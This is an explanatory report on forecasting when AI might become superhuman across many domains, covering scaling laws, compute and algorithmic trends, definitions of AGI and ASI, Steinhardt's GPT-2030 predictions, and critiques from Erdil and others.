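# Forecasting superhuman AI across many domains from scaling trends

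## What scaling trends are and what counts as superhuman

A scaling trend is a regular change over time in a measure of artificial intelligence (AI), such as the computing power developers put into their largest models or how well successive models score on a test. Forecasters often extend these trends a few years past the last data point. Some do so to predict when one general-purpose model will outperform people in many fields at once. Whether the trends can support that prediction depends on what they measure and which people the model has to beat.

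### From predicting text to a scaling law

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

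The loss measures a model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Total training computation is therefore roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

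A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as computation, data or model size grows. For computation, the usual form is:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

E is a floor that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies with the entropy of natural text. The floor exists because even an ideal model cannot predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The second term is the excess over that floor, and b sets how fast it shrinks.

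The excess loss above E shrinks slowly as computation grows. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the values E = 1.7, a = 1070 and b = 0.155. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.90 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.84 at 10²⁵ and 1.80 at 10²⁶. Over that hundredfold increase, the model's uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.0. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining excess, so halving the excess takes nearly 90 times the computation.

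The first widely used law, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had a somewhat different form. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly with model size, data and computation, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula had no floor, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. They recommended using ten times more computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

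Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Although the fitted curves were smooth, the 2020 advice was wrong, partly because Kaplan's team planned every training run to the same length. Training programs make smaller adjustments to a model as a run nears its planned end, so a model measured partway through a long run performs worse than one that has finished a run planned to be that short. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this led Kaplan's team to underestimate how well models do when trained on less text, and it contributed to the conclusion that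 model size should grow faster than the amount of text as computing budgets rise.

The 2022 paper also had an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the paper's data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The refit puts the floor at 1.82, up from 1.69. For the three budgets above, at 20 tokens per parameter, it gives losses of about 1.96, 1.91 and 1.88. The difference between the two floors is larger than the reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase in computation. The excess over the floor still falls by about a third for each tenfold increase in computation.

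Recent theory may explain that stability. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of today's models fix the exponent b at one sixth, very close to the fitted values, while data and design affect only the multiplier a. If they are right, better engineering lowers the curve without making it steeper. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the laws remain largely empirical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also warns against reading a scaling law as a universal theorem, because slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

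### From money to ability

A forecast of superhuman AI needs four steps:

1. Money and chips buy computation.
2. Computation and better algorithms lower the loss.
3. Lower loss raises scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.
4. Higher scores reflect real ability.

Scaling laws cover only the second.

The first step depends on budgets, factories and electricity. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Together these account for roughly fourfold annual growth in the computation used for the largest training runs. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, puts that growth at four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

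Algorithms enter at the second step, because a better training method reaches the same loss with fewer operations, as if the developer had bought more chips. Forecasters therefore multiply computation by gains in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. Genewein and colleagues put the algorithmic gain at about threefold a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. In the worked example above, a year of progress at that pace is one tenfold step, which cuts the excess loss by about 30%. The estimate is uncertain, since they also cite a figure of sixfold a year for algorithms, which would double the total.

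At the third step, a small fall in loss can produce a large rise in test scores. Gundlach and colleagues fitted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, against estimated loss and got an S-curve. As loss fell, scores barely moved at first, then climbed rapidly, then levelled off. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, had recently risen about 14% for each tenfold increase in training computation, but training computation explained less than half of the variation in scores across models. While models are still guessing at random on a test, no one can tell from their scores how much more computation they will need before they start to improve.

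The same progress can also look gradual or abrupt depending on how many questions a model must answer correctly to score a point. If its errors are independent, a model that answers 80% of single questions correctly will get five in a row right only about a third of the time. If its accuracy on single questions rises to 95%, it will get five in a row right 77% of the time.

These steps can fail separately. The scaling law might hold while task scores are lower than expected, or scores might rise on tests that are poor measures of useful work. The fourth step is the hardest to check, because benchmark designers favour tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Two popular summary measures have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks into one scale, and the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

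Ability might also improve more than the law suggests, because the floor E limits only how well anything can predict a fixed body of human text, not skill at proving theorems or writing software. Gundlach and colleagues mainly argue that diminishing returns will let cheap models catch up with expensive ones, but they say they are unsure whether this holds once developers train models by trial and error or on model-generated text. Those methods change what a model learns, which a law fitted to text prediction doesn't measure.

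*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in products and from any measurable effect on society. An economist and a computer scientist can give dates decades apart and both be right if they are dating different events. The forecasts discussed here are about when a capability first exists.

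### Better than whom, and at how much?

Whether an AI system counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. In the board game Go, even the weak programs of the 1990s could outplay the median adult, because most adults do not play. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, a professional, by five games to nil, but this left it unclear whether the program could beat the very best players. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player and then a team of five professionals who could consult one another. Superhuman Go could reasonably be dated to the 1990s, 2015, 2016 or 2017, depending on whether the reference group is the median adult, the ordinary professional, the best specialist or a team of top professionals.

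Published scales also use different thresholds. The Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, has five grades. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the middle three require performance at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the top grade, "superhuman", requires outperforming every human. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that the framework places AlphaGo one grade below the top, but Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman in a single domain.

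Even with an agreed scale, showing that a system is superhuman requires measuring people on that scale too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks of general ability lack robust comparisons with human performance, so a claim that a system has passed "the human level" may rest on a small sample of people.

How many tasks a model can do is a separate question from how well it does them. A model may be superhuman at several tasks, at most tasks or at everything, and these are very different predictions. The Levels of AGI framework had only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-level scale and propose five levels, one of which requires a system to operate across most human cognitive domains.

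Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) combine the two dimensions in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues collect several rival definitions, two of which appear below with those of Genewein and colleagues.

| Term | Whom the system must match or beat | Range of tasks |
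|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (expert surveys) | A typical human | Most professions |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten domains of cognition |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median human | Most cognitive tasks |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best human professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all domains of human activity |

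The gap between the top and bottom levels is very large. To make ASI more concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, and require the system to beat them reliably in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools perform better, and people with access to a strong AI model might match anything the model can do. A definition of superhuman performance therefore needs to specify the date and the tools available to the human reference group, as well as who is in it.

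The wording of the question alone can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

"Better than people in many fields" falls between the rows of the table and has at least two readings. On the weaker one, a model performs like a competent specialist in dozens of fields. No single person can do that, so the model has more breadth than any individual, even though it doesn't outperform any specialist in that specialist's own field. Genewein and colleagues say such a system would arguably count as a form of superintelligence, though it falls short of their definition. On the stronger reading, the model beats the best specialists in each of those fields. The Genewein report describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but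 not yet general enough to count as AGI, which means their abilities are uneven.

Trend lines support some of these readings better than others. A trend in benchmark scores can support a claim about several tasks, those on the benchmark and others much like them. A claim about most tasks requires a list of tasks, and a claim about everything includes tasks for which no one has a trend line. For this reason Epoch AI, which defends extrapolation, says that growth in computation cannot be used to predict when general intelligence will arrive. In September 2025 it gave an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement, which was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. The following year, Genewein and colleagues listed, among the work AI had already done, a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become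 infinite in finite time.

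## The case for extrapolating, and a 2023 forecast of models in 2030

Forecasters who extend trends argue that a forecast based on the measured rate of progress will usually be more accurate than one based on a feel for what today's models can do, though they mostly accept that trend lines cannot show when general intelligence will arrive. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) is a detailed example of a trend-based forecast. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published it about three months after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. He tried to describe what a leading language model would be like in 2030, with numbers where he could.

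### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

The terms come from calculus. If f(t) is the value of some quantity today and h is the number of years ahead, then:

- zeroth order: f(t + h) ≈ f(t)
- first order: f(t + h) ≈ f(t) + h × f′(t)

A zeroth-order forecast assumes the future will look like the present, and a first-order forecast assumes the present rate of change will continue. A first-order forecast of a quantity's logarithm predicts exponential growth in that quantity.

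Steinhardt thinks most people's AI forecasts are roughly zeroth-order. They look at the best current system and add whatever improvements "feel reasonable", which leads them to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. He made this mistake himself with Google's Minerva model, which was much better at mathematics than he had expected. He proposes instead to measure the past rate of progress, extend it, and then adjust for any specific reasons to expect a slowdown or speedup.

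His lecture notes, *Forecasting Zeroth and First Order*, illustrate the difference with Covid-19. In February 2020, many people implicitly assumed that the world would look much the same at the end of March. A line through the logarithm of recent case counts would have predicted far better, at least from mid-February to the end of March. But the forecaster has to pick a variable that is already changing. A line through the number of free intensive-care beds, which had barely moved by then, would have predicted almost no change.

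The Covid line also shows how the method fails. With cases doubling every 4.5 days, it implied that everyone on Earth would be infected within four months. Similarly, if Tesla's revenue kept growing at about 50% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2020, it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035. Steinhardt recommends using hard limits like these to bound a forecast, but adds that people tend to underestimate how long trends last. He also asks his students what to do when a first-order forecast of one thing contradicts a zeroth-order forecast of another, and leaves the general question open. For Covid, the growth trend was the better guide, while for Tesla he would bet on the US economy staying stable.

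Even the measured rate can be wrong. The lecture notes put growth in the computation used for the largest AI experiments at tenfold a year. A footnote in a later textbook version, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, compares two successive record-holders, at 1.35 × 10²⁴ and 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and suggests that the recent rate was closer to twofold. Epoch AI's longer series shows four- to fivefold growth a year. Over seven years, tenfold annual growth would multiply computation by nearly 80,000 times as much as twofold growth would.

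### Why a continued trend is the default

Epoch AI follows a similar rule. It finds out how fast something has grown and why, then assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of Epoch AI's longer report, says extrapolation has been a strong baseline over the past decade. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which builds quantitative models of AI development, agree. Their best guess in *AI Futures Model* (2025) is that extrapolating trends has a better historical record than intuition alone.

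This puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a break in the trend. Epoch AI considers six possible reasons for one: scaling might stop working, text might run out, electricity might run short, investors might give up, developers might turn to better algorithms, or they might use their chips to run models instead of training them. It finds none of these compelling, and so projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It argues that some of them could even lead to more scaling. More efficient algorithms, for example, would make each chip more valuable and so probably encourage developers to use more chips.

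A more basic objection is that ideas and data drive progress and computation merely accompanies it. Epoch AI answers that the most important ideas have been general methods for using more computation, and that researchers may need large amounts of computation to find such ideas. Developers can also now use computation to generate training data. Computation is therefore a reasonable proxy for progress as a whole, but it might not produce the same progress if researchers ran out of new ideas, which Epoch AI counts among its key uncertainties.

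Test results show that once models start to make real progress on a task as they scale up, they usually keep improving. This pattern is the basis for predicting ability from computation. Epoch AI therefore treats its extrapolations as a minimum list of what models will probably be able to do, and models may gain unforeseen abilities too. Epoch AI answers the complaint that developers tune their models to pass well-known tests by saying that they did so in the past too, and real abilities still improved along with the scores.

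### Five predictions for 2030

Steinhardt called his hypothetical model GPT2030. His ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his estimates, which would imply a 50% chance that the true value falls outside them. He thought the ranges were probably too narrow, because he had considered only the mainline scenario.

| Prediction | What he extended | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coding, hacking and mathematics | Test scores and crowd forecasts of future scores | Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems; no figure for coding or hacking | None given |
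| Speed | Words per minute of 2023 models | 5 times human speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Parallel copies | GPT-3's training computation, scaled to 2030 | 1.8 million human-years of work | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Shared learning | The number of copies, and ChatGPT's user numbers | 2,500 human-years of learning a day | None given |
| New kinds of training data | Early models that combined text with images or proteins | No figure | None given |

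The evidence for the first prediction was strongest in mathematics. Minerva had scored 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, a gain of more than 30 percentage points in a year. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AI to score 92% by 2025 and to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2028. In programming, the best score on APPS, a hard test, had risen from 7.8% to 25.5%, and Metaculus users expected 80% by 2027. Steinhardt thought a score of 80% would beat all but the very best people.

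He had no comparable series for hacking, but he expected it to improve along with programming, and he expected models to search large bodies of code for flaws more thoroughly than people do. He didn't specify which hackers the model would have to beat. He was much more precise about mathematics, giving a 50% probability that a model would pass a specific test. Given five theorems drawn at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, it would have to prove more of them than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and prove them faster. By late 2026 models were solving open research problems, so this forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

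The speed estimate depends heavily on how one measures human thought. In April 2023 GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 about 1,200. Steinhardt set human thought at 380 words a minute, close to the usual speeds for reading and listening. The research behind that figure counts thought as it occurs, in fragments. Expanding the fragments into full sentences gives about 4,200 words a minute, and by that measure a model at five times Steinhardt's baseline would be less than half as fast as a person. His median estimate of five times human speed is also more a judgment than an extrapolation. After more than ten hours with data on chips and model sizes, he was still very unsure whether models would get faster or slower, and he chose five as roughly the point where further speed would stop being worth much.

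He was more confident that developers could make a model k² times faster by splitting each calculation across more chips, though this would divide its total output by k. With k = 5, a model that normally runs at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, but the same hardware would do a fifth as much work overall.

### How much work the copies could do

A developer that has just trained a model still has the machines it used, and can run copies of the model on them. Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Training it took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and one forward pass, the calculation that produces a single token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training computation would therefore pay for

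3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes.

At 1.33 tokens per word, a person thinks at about 500 tokens a minute, or 2.6 × 10⁸ tokens in a year without sleep. At that rate, 9 × 10¹¹ tokens is about 3,400 human-years of thought.

Model size drops out of this calculation. Training costs about 6ND FLOP and a forward pass about 2N, so the ratio is 3D, or three times the number of training tokens. The more text developers use to train a model, the more work they can get from it for the price of training. Steinhardt carried the figure forward to 2030 in four steps:

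1. He took 10²⁸ FLOP as the size of a 2030 training run, midway on a logarithmic scale between a published projection of 4.7 × 10²⁸ and the Metaculus estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁷. That is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training computation.
2. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and training text each grow with the square root of computation. The work available therefore grows by √33,000, or about 180, which brings 3,400 years to roughly 620,000.
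3. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its computing budget. Correcting for this multiplies the result by four, to about 2.5 million years.
4. Developers might run short of text. If high-quality text were a strict limit, the factor of 180 would shrink to 8. If they generated their own training data, which takes extra computation, it might rise to 300. He settled on a factor of 100.

In the last step, a factor of 100 with the fourfold correction gives 3,400 × 100 × 4, or about 1.4 million years, but he reports 1.8 million, which would require a factor of about 132. The difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million, most of which comes from uncertainty about how much computation and data developers will have.

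The time the work would take is a bigger problem. Steinhardt wrote that 1.8 million copies, running at five times human speed, could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. The developer's machines would then have to do as much computation in 2.4 months as in the whole training run. But he also allowed for training runs of up to 1.2 years, and after a run that long the same machines would need another 1.2 years to do the work, however fast each copy ran. He thought a developer with strong reasons might find ten times more hardware, which would be enough to finish within 2.4 months.

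Steinhardt also corrected one figure. He had first written that the developer could instead run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed and get a year's work from each in three days. Tom Davidson, another AI forecaster, pointed out that this amounted to free computation. Under Steinhardt's rule, the number of copies falls by a factor of k³, which leaves about 14,400.

Even with these corrections, the quantities are very large. Doing 1.8 million human-years of work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million full-time workers, close to the entire labour force of Germany, because a human-year here means a year of uninterrupted thought.

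The estimate for shared learning uses the same numbers. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so developers can merge what each copy learns and share it with all of them. Steinhardt credits this point to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. If training took 1.2 years, the hardware could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. As a check, Steinhardt estimated from ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023 that it was producing about 50,000 person-days of text a day, and he thought a twentyfold increase plausible. Both estimates give at least a million copies. In one day, a million copies would gain a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which he rounds down to 2,500.

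"Human-equivalent learning" is a generous description of this. As one reader of the post objected, a person who studies for years looks for gaps in their knowledge and works on them. A model that learns from its users gets only the questions they ask, which are mostly about things they expect it to do well.

Steinhardt gave two reasons for his fifth prediction but had no trend to support it. He expected companies to pay for models that could explain and edit proteins or engineering designs, and he expected developers who were running out of text to look for other large stores of data, such as genomes and images of the sky. A model trained on such data might understand stars and genes much better than people do but still be bad at simple physical tasks. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own by 2030.

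### The argument from human evolution

Test scores told Steinhardt how fast models were improving at mathematics and programming. To explain why these abilities should pass the human level before others do, he used a different argument:

1. Evolution shaped what people are good at, while a model's abilities come from its training data, much of it from the internet.
2. Evolution favoured sight and movement over a very long time. It did not specialise people for mathematics.
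3. Human performance is therefore a high bar in tasks like recognising what happens in a video, and a much lower one in mathematics, programming and hacking.
4. There is no strong reason for a model's abilities to level off at or just below the human level.
5. So by the time models match people at video recognition, they will probably be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking.

The argument implies an order of events but no dates. The third premise is more convincing for people in general than for specialists, since a professional mathematician has spent decades developing abilities that evolution didn't provide. Even where humans are weak, a model can surpass them only if something in its training teaches the skill. Another reader put this problem differently, suggesting that a model that gets better at predicting human writing might just get better at reproducing human mistakes.

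Newer training methods largely answer that last objection. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust the model towards the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model can then surpass the people whose text it first learned from. But this also offers a second explanation for why mathematics and programming came first, which is that their answers are unusually easy to check. The two explanations make different predictions about work that is recent in evolutionary terms and hard to check, such as business strategy. Models should beat people easily there too if Steinhardt's argument is right, but progress should be slower if what matters is how easily answers can be checked. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that reinforcement learning does work in such fields but takes longer and needs more computation, which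 favours the second explanation.

### What would hold such a model back

Steinhardt named three limits on what GPT2030's owners could do with so much labour. First, its skills would be uneven, and it would fail at some tasks that people find easy. Second, experiments take time and money, however quickly the model thinks. Third, it could work only so long without human help. Models in 2023 could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck, and his very rough guess was that by 2030 they would manage several days of human-equivalent work before someone had to correct or restart them. At five times human speed, a person would still have to check in every several hours.

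He inferred from these limits that the effects would be largest in tasks that suit the model's strengths, need only data that it can collect quickly, and either break down into reliable steps or have results that a computer can check. Mathematics meets all three conditions, and he expected models to automate almost all research in it. In machine learning, he expected models to run experiments and write up the results while people chose the questions, giving a graduate student the resources of a professor with several strong students. Hacking also meets the conditions, so he expected serious misuse as well.

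Several readers noticed that he had left out acceleration. If a 2030 model would greatly speed up AI research, they argued, then a 2027 model should already speed it up somewhat, and the abilities he predicted for 2030 would arrive earlier. His method, a first-order forecast, is supposed to include adjustments for likely speedups, and his own predictions about machine-learning research gave him a reason to make one. One reader also doubted that autonomy would grow so slowly, arguing that a model able to work reliably for a day across many kinds of task would soon learn to work for weeks. Another replied that even capable employees need to check in every few days, because their idea of what the manager wants goes out of date.

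### The argument in 2026

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, first published its case in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. The argument has the same basic form as Steinhardt's but relies on more trends, and the feedback from AI into AI research is central to it.

It attributes recent progress to four things: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that gives models memory and tools so that they can work as agents. Effective compute, which underlies these, has grown about twelvefold a year. If that continued until around 2028, developers could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That is the same increase as from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4.

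When one source of progress has weakened, researchers have so far found another. In 2024, many people thought larger training runs were becoming less effective, but reinforcement learning took off that same year. 80,000 Hours estimates that a new source has appeared every year or two and expects at least one more by 2030. That expectation is also an extrapolation from only a handful of cases.

Its most direct forecast uses the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures on programming, cybersecurity and AI research tasks. By September 2026, models could complete tasks that take people about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. A working month is around 167 hours, nearly six doublings away, so models would reach month-long tasks in 2028. They would reach tasks of several years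 a year or two later. At the old rate, they would not reach month-long tasks until early 2030.

In most of the recent surprises, AI has progressed faster than expected. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had all but solved it by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, beginning around the time developers released the first reasoning models. Those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

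80,000 Hours also extrapolates AI revenue. Companies were spending about $100 billion a year on leading AI models in late 2026, and revenue had more than tripled each year for over four years. At that pace it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, which 80,000 Hours takes as a sign that AI could do most remote work. This is the same kind of extrapolation as the Tesla calculation. The AI Futures Project concedes that there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off, but gives it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work. One advantage of revenue over benchmarks is that customers have reason not to pay for abilities that exist only on tests.

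AI progress could also accelerate through the feedback loop that Steinhardt's readers had missed in his post, in which AI tools speed up AI research. 80,000 Hours cites AI Futures Project estimates that these tools had made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive by 2026 and would make them 20 times as productive in 2028 if the trend held. That might be enough to visibly speed up AI progress as a whole, and 80,000 Hours thinks three to five years of progress could then happen in less than one. Whether this would happen depends partly on whether work can be divided among any number of copies, as Steinhardt assumes in his figure of 1.8 million years. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of splitting up research and combining the results.

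80,000 Hours thinks the strongest argument against its position is that, even if AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming, most jobs also involve vague goals, long projects and a lot of context, which are hard to train for with reinforcement learning. If a software engineer spends half their time writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster, their total output doesn't quite double. 80,000 Hours replies that models are also improving at messier tasks, though from a lower starting point.

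The article predicts that whether AI can sustain its own progress will become clear between about 2028 and 2032. Funding and the supply of chips, electricity and trained researchers cannot keep growing at their present rates much beyond then, so either AI will be contributing enough by that time to sustain progress or progress will slow. The author gives about a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects arriving within the next few years, 30% to its arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to other outcomes, but says these estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

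## The case against reading future abilities off trend lines

Critics of trend-based forecasts disagree with one another. Ege Erdil thinks forecasts that extend current abilities are too slow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect fast technical progress, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that current methods can produce human-level AI.

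### Abilities that have no trend line yet

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend only if there are already data points to fit. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bases his argument on this limit in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He accepts that trends are often the better guide to how fast models will improve at tasks they already do passably. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks that models can't do yet, and he thinks extrapolation fails for those tasks.

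His evidence is a series of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would do best at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. Deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks though no one understands how they work internally. Later, economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. That description fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

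Erdil's most detailed example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu used other researchers' findings that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation by computer vision would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks it could perform. Multiplying these gives 4.6% of tasks. If AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 30%, and labour is half of their total cost, the total cost falls by 15%, which raises productivity by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. But the 20% reflects what researchers in 2023 thought such models could do, and new abilities would raise it. If it rose to 60%, the estimated gain would triple.

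These examples count for less against Steinhardt or Epoch AI than Erdil implies. Frey and Osborne, the economists who described AI as making prediction cheaper, and Acemoglu all assumed that AI would remain the same kind of technology, which is close to what Steinhardt calls a zeroth-order forecast. Robin Hanson's forecast supports Erdil better. In 2012 Hanson, an economist, asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI would take a century or more. A straight line through the scores on a new robotics test could mislead in the same way. If models score close to zero, the line might not reach the maximum score for decades or centuries, but scores on past tests have not risen in straight lines.

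### Reasoning from the brain

Where there is no trend, Erdil asks how hard a task is in itself: how much computation and data a person needs to learn it, and how expensive it is to tell a model whether it has done the task well. The human brain gives him an upper limit. He lists four conditions that would together be enough to build a neural network able to do any mental task a person can do:

1. About 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run it, which is roughly what researchers estimate the brain does.
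2. About 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, because a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30.
3. As much training data as a person takes in while learning.
4. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes that a search could find with far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Erdil bases the first number on the size of the genome. The second is his physical limit on the useful computation in all of evolution.

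Developers already meet the first three requirements on most tasks. They passed 10²⁴ FLOP in training only around 2023, so earlier failures to match people are weak evidence about whether it is possible. The algorithm is still missing, and Erdil estimates the chance of finding it by 2030. He estimates that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total, which leaves 15 to 19 tenfold steps before 10⁴⁵. He treats each step as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, that would cover three of those steps, which gives a 16% to 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets 10%.

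He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation, and he expects the first human-level systems to be built that way. But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption of equal steps. With 10⁴⁰ as the upper limit, the same method would give 21% to 30% before halving. The method also takes the thousandfold growth from a trend line, so Erdil's alternative still relies on extrapolation for its date.

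Erdil also infers an order of events from the brain. His earlier article, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers find formal reasoning easy and perception and movement hard. Steinhardt's argument from evolution starts from the same observation, but Erdil adds a reason to think that evolution designed the way people learn and not the skills themselves. Recording the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. The genome holds about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less, so it can specify a learning method and some instincts but not the strength of each connection.

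People should therefore have their best learning algorithms for tasks that are both very old and important for survival and reproduction. Communication is old, for example, but being good at it brought little advantage while other members of the species were bad at it. Erdil suggests a rough test for whether evolution has left people poorly optimised for a task: how far the best people outperform the median person after equal training. The gap is large in mathematical research and small in walking. AI also masters a task earlier when training data is plentiful, since a model can read far more than a person can in a lifetime.

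| Kind of task | How Erdil's reasoning moves the forecast |
|---|---|
| Tasks models already do passably | Hardly at all; the measured trend is usually the better guide |
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Earlier, though good training data is scarce |
| Software engineering, novels, music and digital art | Earlier, with plenty of training data |
| Senior management that people can do remotely | Partly earlier; lack of data and legal and social reasons keep people in the posts |
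| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Later than the desk work above, but sooner than a straight line from today's poor results |

Contrary to a common assumption, Erdil treats a job's need for scientific skill as a sign that AI will eventually do the job well. A 2023 study that Acemoglu used treated it as a sign that the job would resist automation by language models. The order in which Erdil expects AI to gain abilities has held up so far. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman writes that virtually all visible progress is still in work done inside a computer, and that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT for the public to try.

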